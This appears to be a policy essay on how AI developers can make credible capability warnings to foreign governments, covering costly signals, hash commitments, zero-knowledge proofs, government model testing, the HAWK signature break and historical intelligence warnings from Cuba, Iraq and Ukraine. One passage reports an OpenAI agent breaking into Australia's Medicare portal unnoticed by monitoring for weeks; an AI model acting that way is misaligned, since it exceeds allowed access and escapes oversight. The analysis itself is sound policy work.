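Investors matter more now that Anthropic has gone public in what The Business Times called the biggest initial public offering in history. A company that wants a high share price may be tempted to exaggerate what its models can do. But American securities law lets investors sue a listed company that misleads them about important facts, so false statements now carry some legal risk.

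A company loyal to its home state could stay silent about a finding that embarrassed its government, or stress one that supported its government's policy. In his November essay, Amodei backed three bills to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and OpenAI has also supported them. Officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI served the same policy. Even friendly governments may remember American claims about Iraq's weapons, which a later section covers. President Trump, by contrast, calls talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China.

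In September 2026 the Associated Press asked analysts and former insiders what the companies hoped to gain from their warnings (published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before going public. He also expected them to use safety to justify building a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of human extinction drew attention away from present dangers such as the use of AI in war.

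Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, pointed out that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, not asking for more oversight from CAISI. This is the most serious criticism for a foreign government, because it concerns the independence of the test as well as the company's motives. Stosz's current job at Transluce, which evaluates models for these companies, gives him an interest in the matter but doesn't invalidate his criticism.

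Not all critics think the warnings are exaggerated. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thinks the danger is real and that the companies' talk weakens the political will to address it. Someone who accepts his view should distrust the companies' proposed remedies more than their descriptions of the danger.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That weakens the theory that it invented its concerns for the share sale, but it could have wanted to burden rivals for just as long. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". In November Amodei went further than the promises Stosz had criticised by asking Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies,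 and to let the government halt work on models too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors.

### Would an exaggerator do the same?

Bourgeois answered a question about motives by pointing to something the company had done. This makes sense if the act is a *costly signal*, one that a speaker would not find worth sending if the claim were false. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can *sink costs* by paying in advance, for instance to mobilise troops, or *tie his hands* by making a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking.

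Leaders in Fearon's models never bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found that bluffing becomes possible when a single act combines the two. Mobilisation, for example, costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war.

The leaders Fearon describes are signalling their own intentions, whereas a developer is making a claim about a model that it may have misunderstood. Doing something expensive to back its warning can show at most that the company believes it.

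A high cost alone doesn't make a warning credible. A company that delays a release loses sales worth C and gains B if the delay convinces the government. If the model really is dangerous, the company also saves D by avoiding lawsuits and accidents. A truthful company therefore delays if B + D is greater than C, while an exaggerating company delays only if B is greater than C. The government can use the delay to tell them apart only if C is between B and B + D.

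If B is $600 million, D is $800 million and C is $1 billion, only the truthful company delays. If a coming share sale doubled B to $1.2 billion, both companies would delay, so the government would learn nothing from it. Governments can't observe these sums, but they can ask what else the company might gain from waiting and whether it could have released the model anyway. Some officials suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users of Mythos, which the company denied. If the officials were right, restricting access would have cost Anthropic much less.

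On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay uses up about half of a typical lead, which a company that did not believe in the danger would be reluctant to give up. The delay would be stronger evidence that Anthropic believes its own warning if the company had not just sold shares and were not lobbying Congress for safety laws, since both give it more to gain from being believed.

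How much a company loses by delaying also depends on what its competitors do. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing development. If they all paused together, none would lose ground to the others, so each would give up less than if it paused alone. A joint pause may be much the best policy for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what each company believes than a pause by one company alone.

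Another weakness of OpenAI's paused training as a signal is that outsiders cannot easily see it. A foreign official can tell whether a product is on sale but not what a company is running in its data centres. Until an auditor or the company's own staff confirm the pause, the announcement is itself a claim the company could make without pausing anything. A pause may also follow an accident that left the company little choice, in which case the accident is better evidence of danger than the pause.

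The value of an *admission against interest* depends on which interest it damages. When OpenAI told Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, it exposed itself to an inquiry and public anger. But the admission also showed how capable the agent was, and a company that wanted to seem powerful might not mind that. An admission that the company's monitoring had missed the breach for weeks would be harder to explain away, because it would make the company look careless without making its product look strong.

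Reassuring statements from an alarmist company deserve attention because they go against its bias. Kydd mentions an earlier model by Randall Calvert in which an adviser who speaks against his known bias is highly informative. Anthropic played down its own quantum attacks, which a company that exaggerated whenever it could would not have done. A government should therefore record how often a developer calls its own findings minor, and give more weight to the developer's alarms if it often does.

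Amodei risks little for now by calling for a law that could halt his own company's work, because Congress may never pass it and it would bind his rivals too. A company could commit itself immediately by letting an institute chosen by the foreign government test the model and publish its conclusion, whatever the result. With the test in the worked example, a truthful company would have a 10 percent chance of a negative result, and an exaggerator a 90 percent chance. Inviting the testers would do a truthful company little harm, so it is a better signal than a six-week delay, provided the company can let them in without giving them the dangerous capability.

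## How can a dangerous capability be proved without handing it over?

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for free. *Arrow's paradox* also applies to warnings. A full description of a flaw in banking software would convince any competent cyber agency, but the agency would also learn how to break into banks. Businesses usually get around the paradox with patents or nondisclosure agreements. Neither is much use here, because no court can stop a foreign intelligence service from using what it has read.

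A developer can prove part of what it knows. It can publish a code that commits it to a finding it will reveal later, prove a claim mathematically while keeping the details secret, let the recipient test the model, or publicly break something that nobody relies on.

### Publishing a hash now and the finding later

The hashes that Anthropic published for unpatched Mythos flaws are an example of a *commitment*. A company writes up its finding, computes a hash of the document (a short code that keeps the details secret) and publishes only the hash. Months later it publishes the document, and anyone can compute the hash again to check that the text hasn't changed, because changing a single comma would produce a completely different hash.

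The company can't substitute another document later, because nobody can feasibly find one with the same hash. Anthropic used the hash function SHA-3-224. The best general method of finding two documents with the same hash under this function takes about 2¹¹² attempts, a 34-digit number.

A hash doesn't keep a document secret if outsiders can guess the text. If a company published the hash of the sentence "The model passed the test", anyone could hash that sentence and its opposite and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it. A detailed report on a software flaw is too long to guess, so guessing is mostly a risk for test results and forecasts.

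Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of documents in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The documents covered findings about web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software, among other things. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. The deadline was 20 August for a flaw reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement.

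A hash proves that the company had a particular file by a particular date. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, and Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". As separate evidence of severity, they cited a review of 198 of the model's reports, in which security contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. That is a high rate of agreement, but Anthropic was paying the contractors, and a foreign agency could not read the reports.

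A hash therefore does little to help a government that has to decide in April. It becomes useful later, when anyone can check whether the company kept its promise and whether the finding was as bad as the company said. Even then, a company could cheat by committing to ten different forecasts and revealing only the one that came true. To rule this out, it has to say in advance what each hash covers and promise to reveal them all, as Anthropic did for its 15.

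### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 Google had a finding about quantum computers that it did not want to publish in full. AI developers face the same difficulty when they report a dangerous capability. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. Nobody has built one that large, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be.

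In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two designs for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. The team estimated that either could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates.

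Google's researchers had published such work in full before, but this time they withheld the circuits, the exact lists of operations, in case an attacker could one day run them. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look like scaremongering, which can itself damage a cryptocurrency. So they published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

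In a common illustration, Anna tries to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball are different. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

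Google's proof replaces Ben with a public program that runs the secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks every answer, and counts the qubits and operations. The program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not pick easy ones. They then ran the program inside software that produces a short mathematical proof that this exact program finished without an error. Anyone can check the proof on their own computer without seeing the circuit.

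There were enough tests to expose a bad circuit. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1 percent of inputs would have had less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing them all. One that was wrong on 0.1 percent would pass about once in 8,000 tries, so someone could cheat by making small changes to it until a version passed. This hardly matters, though, because the attack works even if the circuit occasionally fails.

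The proof covers less than the headline figures. The circuit performs one step of the attack, called point addition, on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. This step takes the most computation, and the attack repeats it 28 times. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) takes a formula for the total number of gates from Google's reasoning. By that formula, each repetition uses the faster circuit's 2.1 million gates plus about 0.2 million for looking up values in a table, so the 28 repetitions use roughly 64 million gates, within the 70 million Google claimed. The figures for physical qubits and running time depend on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not test.

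The proof also leaked very little. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that it revealed two general features of their method, but experts would have expected both. A ministry in Beijing or Brasília could check the proof without trusting Google or the US government. That is an advantage because the US government is the only one that *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) mentions consulting.

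### Why one of the authors changed his mind

Just over two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that it had a circuit better than Google's on every measure, with no Toffoli gates. The firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that programming errors in Google's test program let it keep resource-intensive operations out of the count and break a basic rule of quantum computing. Google's verification software accepted the forgery as genuine. Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs only move trust from scientific experts to software and the people who understand it. A ministry that can't audit the software still has to rely on someone else's judgment.

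Cryptographers also discussed the paper on a public forum of NIST, the US standards agency. Simon (2026, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*) usually doubts attacks whose details are secret and which no existing computer can run. Marin Ivezic replied that for this kind of claim the proof was arguably stronger than peer review. Jeffrey Burdges, who said it was not his field, suspected that the tests varied only one of the two points being added and so did little to check how the circuit handled the other. He also thought the secrecy was pointless, because state-backed hackers could hire people to reproduce the result.

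He was right that others could reproduce it. Within two months Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits, with code, that used about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates.

Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, congratulated him. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admitted that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, because one of its earlier papers contained the key technique. He gave three reasons why such secrets leak. First, the announcement attracts people to the problem. (*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition, under way by September, to make the same circuit more efficient.) Second, a solution is easier to find once you know it exists. Third, criminals and spies learn from the proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

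That conclusion probably goes too far for AI developers with software flaws to report. Two months of secrecy may be enough to patch a browser, though it is of little use when encryption must be replaced everywhere, which takes years. Zero-knowledge proofs can work for software flaws in principle, although Babbush and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had mostly demonstrated this on flaws that were already known. The proof should reveal as little as possible about where the flaw is, because an attacker with a capable model could use even a hint to narrow the search.

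A more basic limit is that the method only works for claims that a program can check, such as "this input crashes that server". No program can check whether a model would be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

### Letting the recipient run the test

A government can investigate that broader question by testing the model itself, as Britain's AISI did with Mythos Preview. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, record every request and end access after a few weeks, so the tester learns what the model can do without getting a copy.

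As models improved, AISI went from questioning them in a chat window to setting capture-the-flag challenges and then building simulations of whole attacks, according to its own text, which OODA Loop reproduces in part. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the 32-step attack described in the first section, and a newer version later succeeded in six of ten.

Small differences in reliability matter more in long attacks. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right 96.3 percent of the time to succeed in three attempts out of ten, and 98.4 percent of the time to succeed in six. In real attacks, a model can often recover from a mistake, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in reliability can double the success rate.

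Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by luck nearly one time in five. A government should therefore be confident that Mythos can carry out such an attack, but much less confident about how often it would succeed or how fast it is improving.

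AISI told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result shows what an attacker could do with Mythos against an undefended network. It does not show what Mythos would do unprompted.

The published results gave attackers nothing they could use directly, because the network was invented. The results convince the British government, and they convince other governments to the extent that those governments trust AISI. But a tester with the same access could have searched real software for flaws, so a developer would be very unlikely to offer that access to a hostile state.

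A government without access to a model might still be able to test it. Brazil's cyber agency, for example, could build a practice network, hide a secret string in it, as in a capture-the-flag challenge, and give the developer an hour to retrieve the string with the model. The agency could not be sure that the model, rather than a team of human experts, had done the work, but setting 50 different networks for the same hour would make a human team much less plausible. The agency could see from its logs how the model got in, so the networks should contain only flaws that are already public.

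### Breaking something nobody uses

In July 2026 Anthropic published a complete attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, along with the code to run it. It could do so safely because nobody relied on HAWK. The scheme was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST competition for new digital signatures, which show that a message comes from its supposed sender. The winners are meant to withstand quantum computers.

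Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key for HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided for people to attack. For the two versions meant for real use, Anthropic's estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², according to The Hacker News (2026). Both attacks would still take far more operations than any computer can perform.

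The attack built on work by van Gent and Pulles (2025), who had shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could roughly halve its security, measured in bits. They did not find one that would weaken the current design this much, but Mythos did. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) then proved that this symmetry reduces the attacker's task to a well-studied problem of about half the original size.

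A sceptic in any country can check the result without following the proof. They can generate a new HAWK-256 key and run Anthropic's program, which takes an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program then signs a message with the key it has recovered, and NIST's reference software checks the signature.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the result in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It announced the result on the NIST forum on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that a cryptographer replied within about five hours that an independent check had confirmed it. The Hacker News saw no replies when it looked and found no independent reproduction of the full HAWK-256 attack, so the early check may have covered only the mathematics.

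The designers' response is better evidence, because they had the most to lose. About 17 hours after the announcement, they withdrew HAWK from the competition. Their statement, as The Hacker News summarises it, confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which measures how hard the main calculation is. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. NIST marked the scheme as withdrawn. The designers had known about the attack since June, so the 17 hours don't measure how fast experts can judge such a claim.

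Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that it was less secure than hoped but not completely broken. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

Anthropic's other result from July was much harder to check. Mythos made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires the target to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct. A foreign ministry should therefore ask for a result it can run, even if it is less impressive.

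Running the HAWK program proves that the attack works, but not that an AI model found it. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with Mythos needs to know both. Anthropic says the model took 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and that the person supervising it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Outsiders cannot check these claims. Ducas thought the last step of such an attack is often easier than finding the right direction, and Leiden University reports that a human reached similar results later that week. Knowing that an attack existed may have helped that person, as Gidney's second reason suggests.

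Open demonstration stops being harmless once people use the target. Even an attack on a small practice version would reveal the method for breaking the full one. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reported that Anthropic had not yet worked out how researchers, companies and governments should respond to such a discovery. (A later section covers the December encryption warning and the Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

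If the attack is practical, the developer can prove it in private. A ministry generates a new pair of keys for a signature scheme, keeps the secret key and sends the developer the public one. If the developer returns a validly signed message, it must have broken the scheme, and the ministry learns nothing about how. This does not work for an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built.

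### Absences, forecasts and biology

A developer can't use failed attempts, however many, to prove to a government that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 straight failures.

Even 300 failures would only show that the model fails when testers use it that way. In the AES project, Claude at first answered firmly that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher got it to keep trying with short, badly typed messages, which Anthropic has published, and it found the new method about three days later. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model lacked the ability.

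A zero-knowledge proof can't rule out a more dangerous capability than the one it proves. Google could prove that it had a circuit with fewer than 1,200 qubits, but not that no smaller circuit exists, which is what a bank thinking of delaying its new encryption would most like to know.

Forecasts are also hard to prove. A hash can show that a company made a prediction in April, but not that the prediction is right. Simon asked how much safety margin there was between the attack and 2029, the year by which Google plans to have replaced its own vulnerable encryption, and noted that the paper did not really discuss this. Ivezic pointed out in the same thread that breaking another common system, RSA-2048, would take 6.5 billion operations in sequence, about 650,000 times as many as the roughly 10,000 that the best quantum machines had managed. A proof about a circuit can't show how fast engineers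 will close that gap. Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10 and 50 percent. A government can ask for such probabilities, and for predictions about the next six months that it can check.

Biological capabilities are probably the hardest to prove safely. A computer can test a software exploit in seconds, but only laboratory work can show whether instructions for making a pathogen are correct. That takes weeks or months, and a successful test would produce the pathogen. Testers can instead have people make a harmless organism with the model's help, but they then have to argue that the dangerous one would be no harder to make.

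A government that receives a warning could test the model with questions its own biologists have already answered in unpublished work. Correct answers would show that the model can produce information it could not have copied from the internet, and the government would learn nothing new about making weapons. But it would have to trust the developer not to keep the questions, which may be sensitive. The test also would not show whether the model can guide a beginner through months of laboratory work, which is what the government most needs to find out.

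## What do warnings between governments show about being believed?

Intelligence agencies face the same problem as a developer that can't publish its findings. They may know something foreign governments need to hear, but proving it would reveal how they know. Governments have exchanged such warnings for decades, so historians can check which were true, who believed them and what happened next.

### The disclosure dilemma

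*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019), examines why states often keep quiet when they have evidence that another state is breaking an international rule. It finds that states fear exposing how they obtained the information, known as their *sources and methods*. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* gives an example from 1978, when American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries act against the programme, but they withheld it.

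A state faces a *disclosure dilemma* only if revealing a secret would bring both a gain and a loss. The gain is usually pressure from other states on the violator. The loss, which Carnegie and Carson call an *adaptation cost*, is the harm done when others learn the secret and change their behaviour. Someone who sees his phone calls reported in a newspaper will stop using that phone, and an informant may go to prison or die.

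Governments can protect their secrets by publishing a conclusion without the details behind it, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing", but a war crimes court can't indict anyone on a bare conclusion. Listeners also suspect manipulation when the details are missing, because a state that accuses a rival usually gains if others believe it. Showing everything to close allies is safer than publishing it, but often reaches too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret reactor and still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

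Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that can keep secrets. The informed state shows its evidence to a few of the body's officials. The body's experts compare it with what they know from other sources, and the body then tells all its members its conclusions without sharing the evidence. For this to work, the informed state must trust the body to keep the secret, and the other members must trust it to judge fairly.

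The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, used a version of this procedure with North Korea. Samples its inspectors took in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste, and in February 1993 the agency showed them to its governing board in a closed session. The photographs fitted the agency's samples, and the board demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

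In *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) tested their theory with data on the intelligence that states gave the IAEA and on all cases of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

Better secrecy may explain only part of the fall in suspected facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from its inspectors. The agency then shifted from routine inspections towards looking for secret sites (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2012). The Cold War had also just ended.

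States also have reasons for silence that a secure office can't remove. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making the violator look more threatening to others. A government that wants to preserve the rule may therefore stay silent about a violation, even if it has no source to protect.

An international body that relies on intelligence from states also learns mainly what those states want it to know. States readily report their rivals but rarely their allies or themselves, and outsiders can't see what they withhold. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both national agencies and international inspectors, but thinks arms control can't be verified effectively without it. One risk is leaks, as in 2012, when the Associated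 Press published a leaked graph that supposedly showed Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion, and physicists found an error in it. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA would lose credibility if it did not vet and handle such material carefully.

### When the secrets belong to a company

Carnegie and Carson apply their theory to companies too, because trade disputes often depend on a firm's costs, contracts and profits. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to reveal what the firms paid for their inputs, saying that competitors would benefit. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting trade secrets or hiding unfair support. A developer that won't explain how it tested a model gives outsiders similar reason to suspect that it is hiding something.

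The theory applies well here. A developer wants to keep its training methods and customers' names from competitors, much as a shipbuilder wants to hide its costs. An international office could question the developer's testers, read their records under strict rules and publish only a conclusion, usually without needing the model's weights.

The motive for disclosure applies less well to AI developers. In Carnegie and Carson's account, states give secrets to an international body to incriminate a rival or clear themselves. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model may be incriminating itself, so it needs some other reason to speak, such as a legal duty. Without one, a confidential office might hear a lot about rival companies' misbehaviour but little about what developers find in their own tests. It also couldn't order developers to say more. Carnegie and Carson point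 out that a government can demand documents from firms on its territory, which an international body can't do because it has no territory.

If a secret leaks, a spy agency may lose a source or a shipbuilder may lose a contract, but a leaked method of attacking power grids could hurt people everywhere. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. He thought the systems were still useful because they kept most others out. That level of security is reasonable for data on shipbuilding costs but would be reckless for a working cyberattack. An international AI office should therefore ask for the attack itself only when it can't reach a conclusion by testing the model as the previous section described.

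### Why a good warning may get no response

A government can believe a warning and still do nothing. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examined this problem in the prevention of wars. It arises partly because a leader who accepts a warning has to decide what to do about it. If every option is expensive or unpopular, the leader may be tempted to put off the decision by asking for more evidence. The problem has persisted, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* finds that even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

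*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. The recipient has to notice it, accept it, put it ahead of other business and then respond. A minister will ask whether the messenger is competent and honest, and whether the message is specific enough to act on. The minister also has to accept the drawbacks of acting, which include looking foolish if nothing happens.

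Hindsight makes these judgements look easier than they were. After a disaster, investigators search the files for the warning that came true and pay less attention to the false ones that arrived in the same month. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often warnings succeed, because few people write histories of threats that never materialised, but they are more useful for seeing what recipients looked at when deciding whether to believe a warning.

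### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Cuba, and photo analysts found Soviet missile sites in the pictures. President Kennedy decided on a naval blockade, and on 22 October, a few hours before he announced it, his envoys briefed the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, went to Paris with Sherman Kent of the CIA to see President de Gaulle. According to Kent (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, de Gaulle told Acheson that he needed no evidence, since Kennedy would not have sent so eminent a man to misinform him. Acheson thought de Gaulle would be interested anyway and had Kent come in. De Gaulle then studied the photographs through a reading glass, recognised an anti-aircraft missile site and showed no sign of doubt. Kent therefore calls a popular version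 of the story, in which de Gaulle waved the photographs away because Kennedy's word was enough, only half right. Kent had described the scene in the same way within weeks of the meeting, in a report that appears among the official records as the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*.

The photographs alone could not have convinced many people. Kent wrote that an amateur could make out some long cylinders and what looked like oil trucks, and had to take the rest on faith. Even the President's brother did too. The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* quotes Robert Kennedy as saying, "I, for one, had to take their word for it." Britain's Air Ministry was one of the few recipients with its own experts, and it asked for the pictures so that its experts could analyse them.

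People who did not know Kennedy or Acheson were harder to persuade. The British press was almost universally sceptical the morning after the announcement, and some journalists suggested forgery. They had some reason to be suspicious. In April 1961 the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, had shown diplomats a photograph of a supposed Cuban defector's plane, without knowing that the CIA had painted the markings on it. This time the Americans released pictures of the missile sites with the locations removed.

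André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written that American intelligence services sometimes made mistakes. When Kent offered to show him the photographs, Fontaine said he was already prepared to believe them, because Fidel Castro had complained the day before about American planes over Cuba. Castro had no wish to help Kennedy, so his complaint was good independent evidence that the Americans had been taking photographs there.

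Carnegie and Carson quote a CIA memorandum from March 1963 in which the director concluded that the public disclosures had damaged the agency's ability to collect intelligence.

De Gaulle supported the blockade, but Kennedy was asking him for little more than support. Kennedy asked more of Canada's Prime Minister, John Diefenbaker. According to Kent, Diefenbaker was plainly impressed by the photographs. That evening he surprised the Americans by proposing that neutral countries inspect the sites, and he did not authorise a higher alert for Canada's air defences until 24 October. He believed the warning but did not want to provoke Moscow or appear to be taking orders from Washington.

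### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, along with drawings of lorries that he said were mobile factories for biological agents. He assured the Council that solid sources supported every statement.

The Americans had drawings of the lorries but no photographs because they relied mainly on a description from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence did not let the CIA question him until 2004. The Council did not know any of this. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

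Unlike the allies in 1962, the Council had its own inspectors in Iraq. Their chief, Hans Blix, said on 14 February that lorry movements in Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. The IAEA was checking President Bush's separate claim in January that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. Washington gave the agency the documents behind the claim. On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the documents were forgeries and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

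The vetting that Carnegie and Carson recommend worked well here. A state handed over its intelligence, and an international body with its own experts showed that some of it was false. But the United States, which had given the warning, also intended to act on it. It invaded Iraq with Britain and other allies on 20 March, without the Council's approval.

Most of the Council's members wanted the inspections to continue, and they disagreed with Washington more about the remedy than the threat. France also suspected that Iraq was hiding something, but its foreign minister answered Powell by proposing to double or triple the number of inspectors. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

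Powell was probably the most trusted member of the American government in 2003, which is why his false claims were so persuasive. De Gaulle's approach in 1962, when he trusted the sort of man the President had sent, would have failed badly with Powell. A messenger's honesty doesn't show that a source he has never met is reliable. When a chief executive presents test results to a foreign minister, the minister should ask to speak to the people who ran the tests.

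### Ukraine, 2021–22

American and British intelligence learned in 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade the whole of Ukraine. In November President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin against invading. The two governments told their allies and Kyiv what they knew, and in the following months made an unusual amount of it public. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* calls the warning a success by any fair measure but says the policy response never matched it.

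Outsiders could check part of the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops near the border, so few governments disputed that they were there. The images couldn't show what Putin intended, and the Americans mostly offered their conclusions about that with sensitive details removed. On 3 February 2022 a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman replied that the declassified information he had just announced was the evidence, and the reporter brought up the earlier American claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

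The fullest account of what the recipients thought appeared in February 2026 and draws on more than 100 interviews with insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. The version in the Taipei Times (2026) concludes that the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but wrongly assumed that it would win quickly. European services failed more seriously because they did not believe Russia would invade at all. According to NDTV, many European officials could not accept that a full-scale war was possible in 21st-century Europe.

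French intelligence had a better argument than that. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said in March 2022 that the country's intelligence services had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia enormous losses and thought Putin had other options. They were right about the losses but wrongly assumed that Putin expected them too. The Americans understood his decision better but shared some of his mistaken expectations about how the war would go. A recipient should therefore judge each claim in a warning separately. A developer may be right about what its model can do and wrong about how much damage criminals will cause with it.

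Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, said in late January that he believed Russia had not yet decided to attack. He was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road. The Germans and the French remembered Powell's speech. They had also seen Russia withdraw many of its troops after a similar build-up in the spring of 2021.

Some details made the warning harder to believe. In January Britain said that Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. According to the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, many people thought this absurd because Murayev was a nobody. Specific claims are usually more useful than vague ones, but an implausible detail that nobody can check gives sceptics a reason to reject the rest of the warning.

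President Macron and the German Chancellor, Olaf Scholz, both went to Moscow in February, still hoping to dissuade Putin. Their visits don't prove that they had dismissed the warning, because a few hours of talks could seem worth trying even to someone who thought war very likely. But they could have prepared while they talked, for example by sending Ukraine weapons, and Germany refused to send any until after the invasion.

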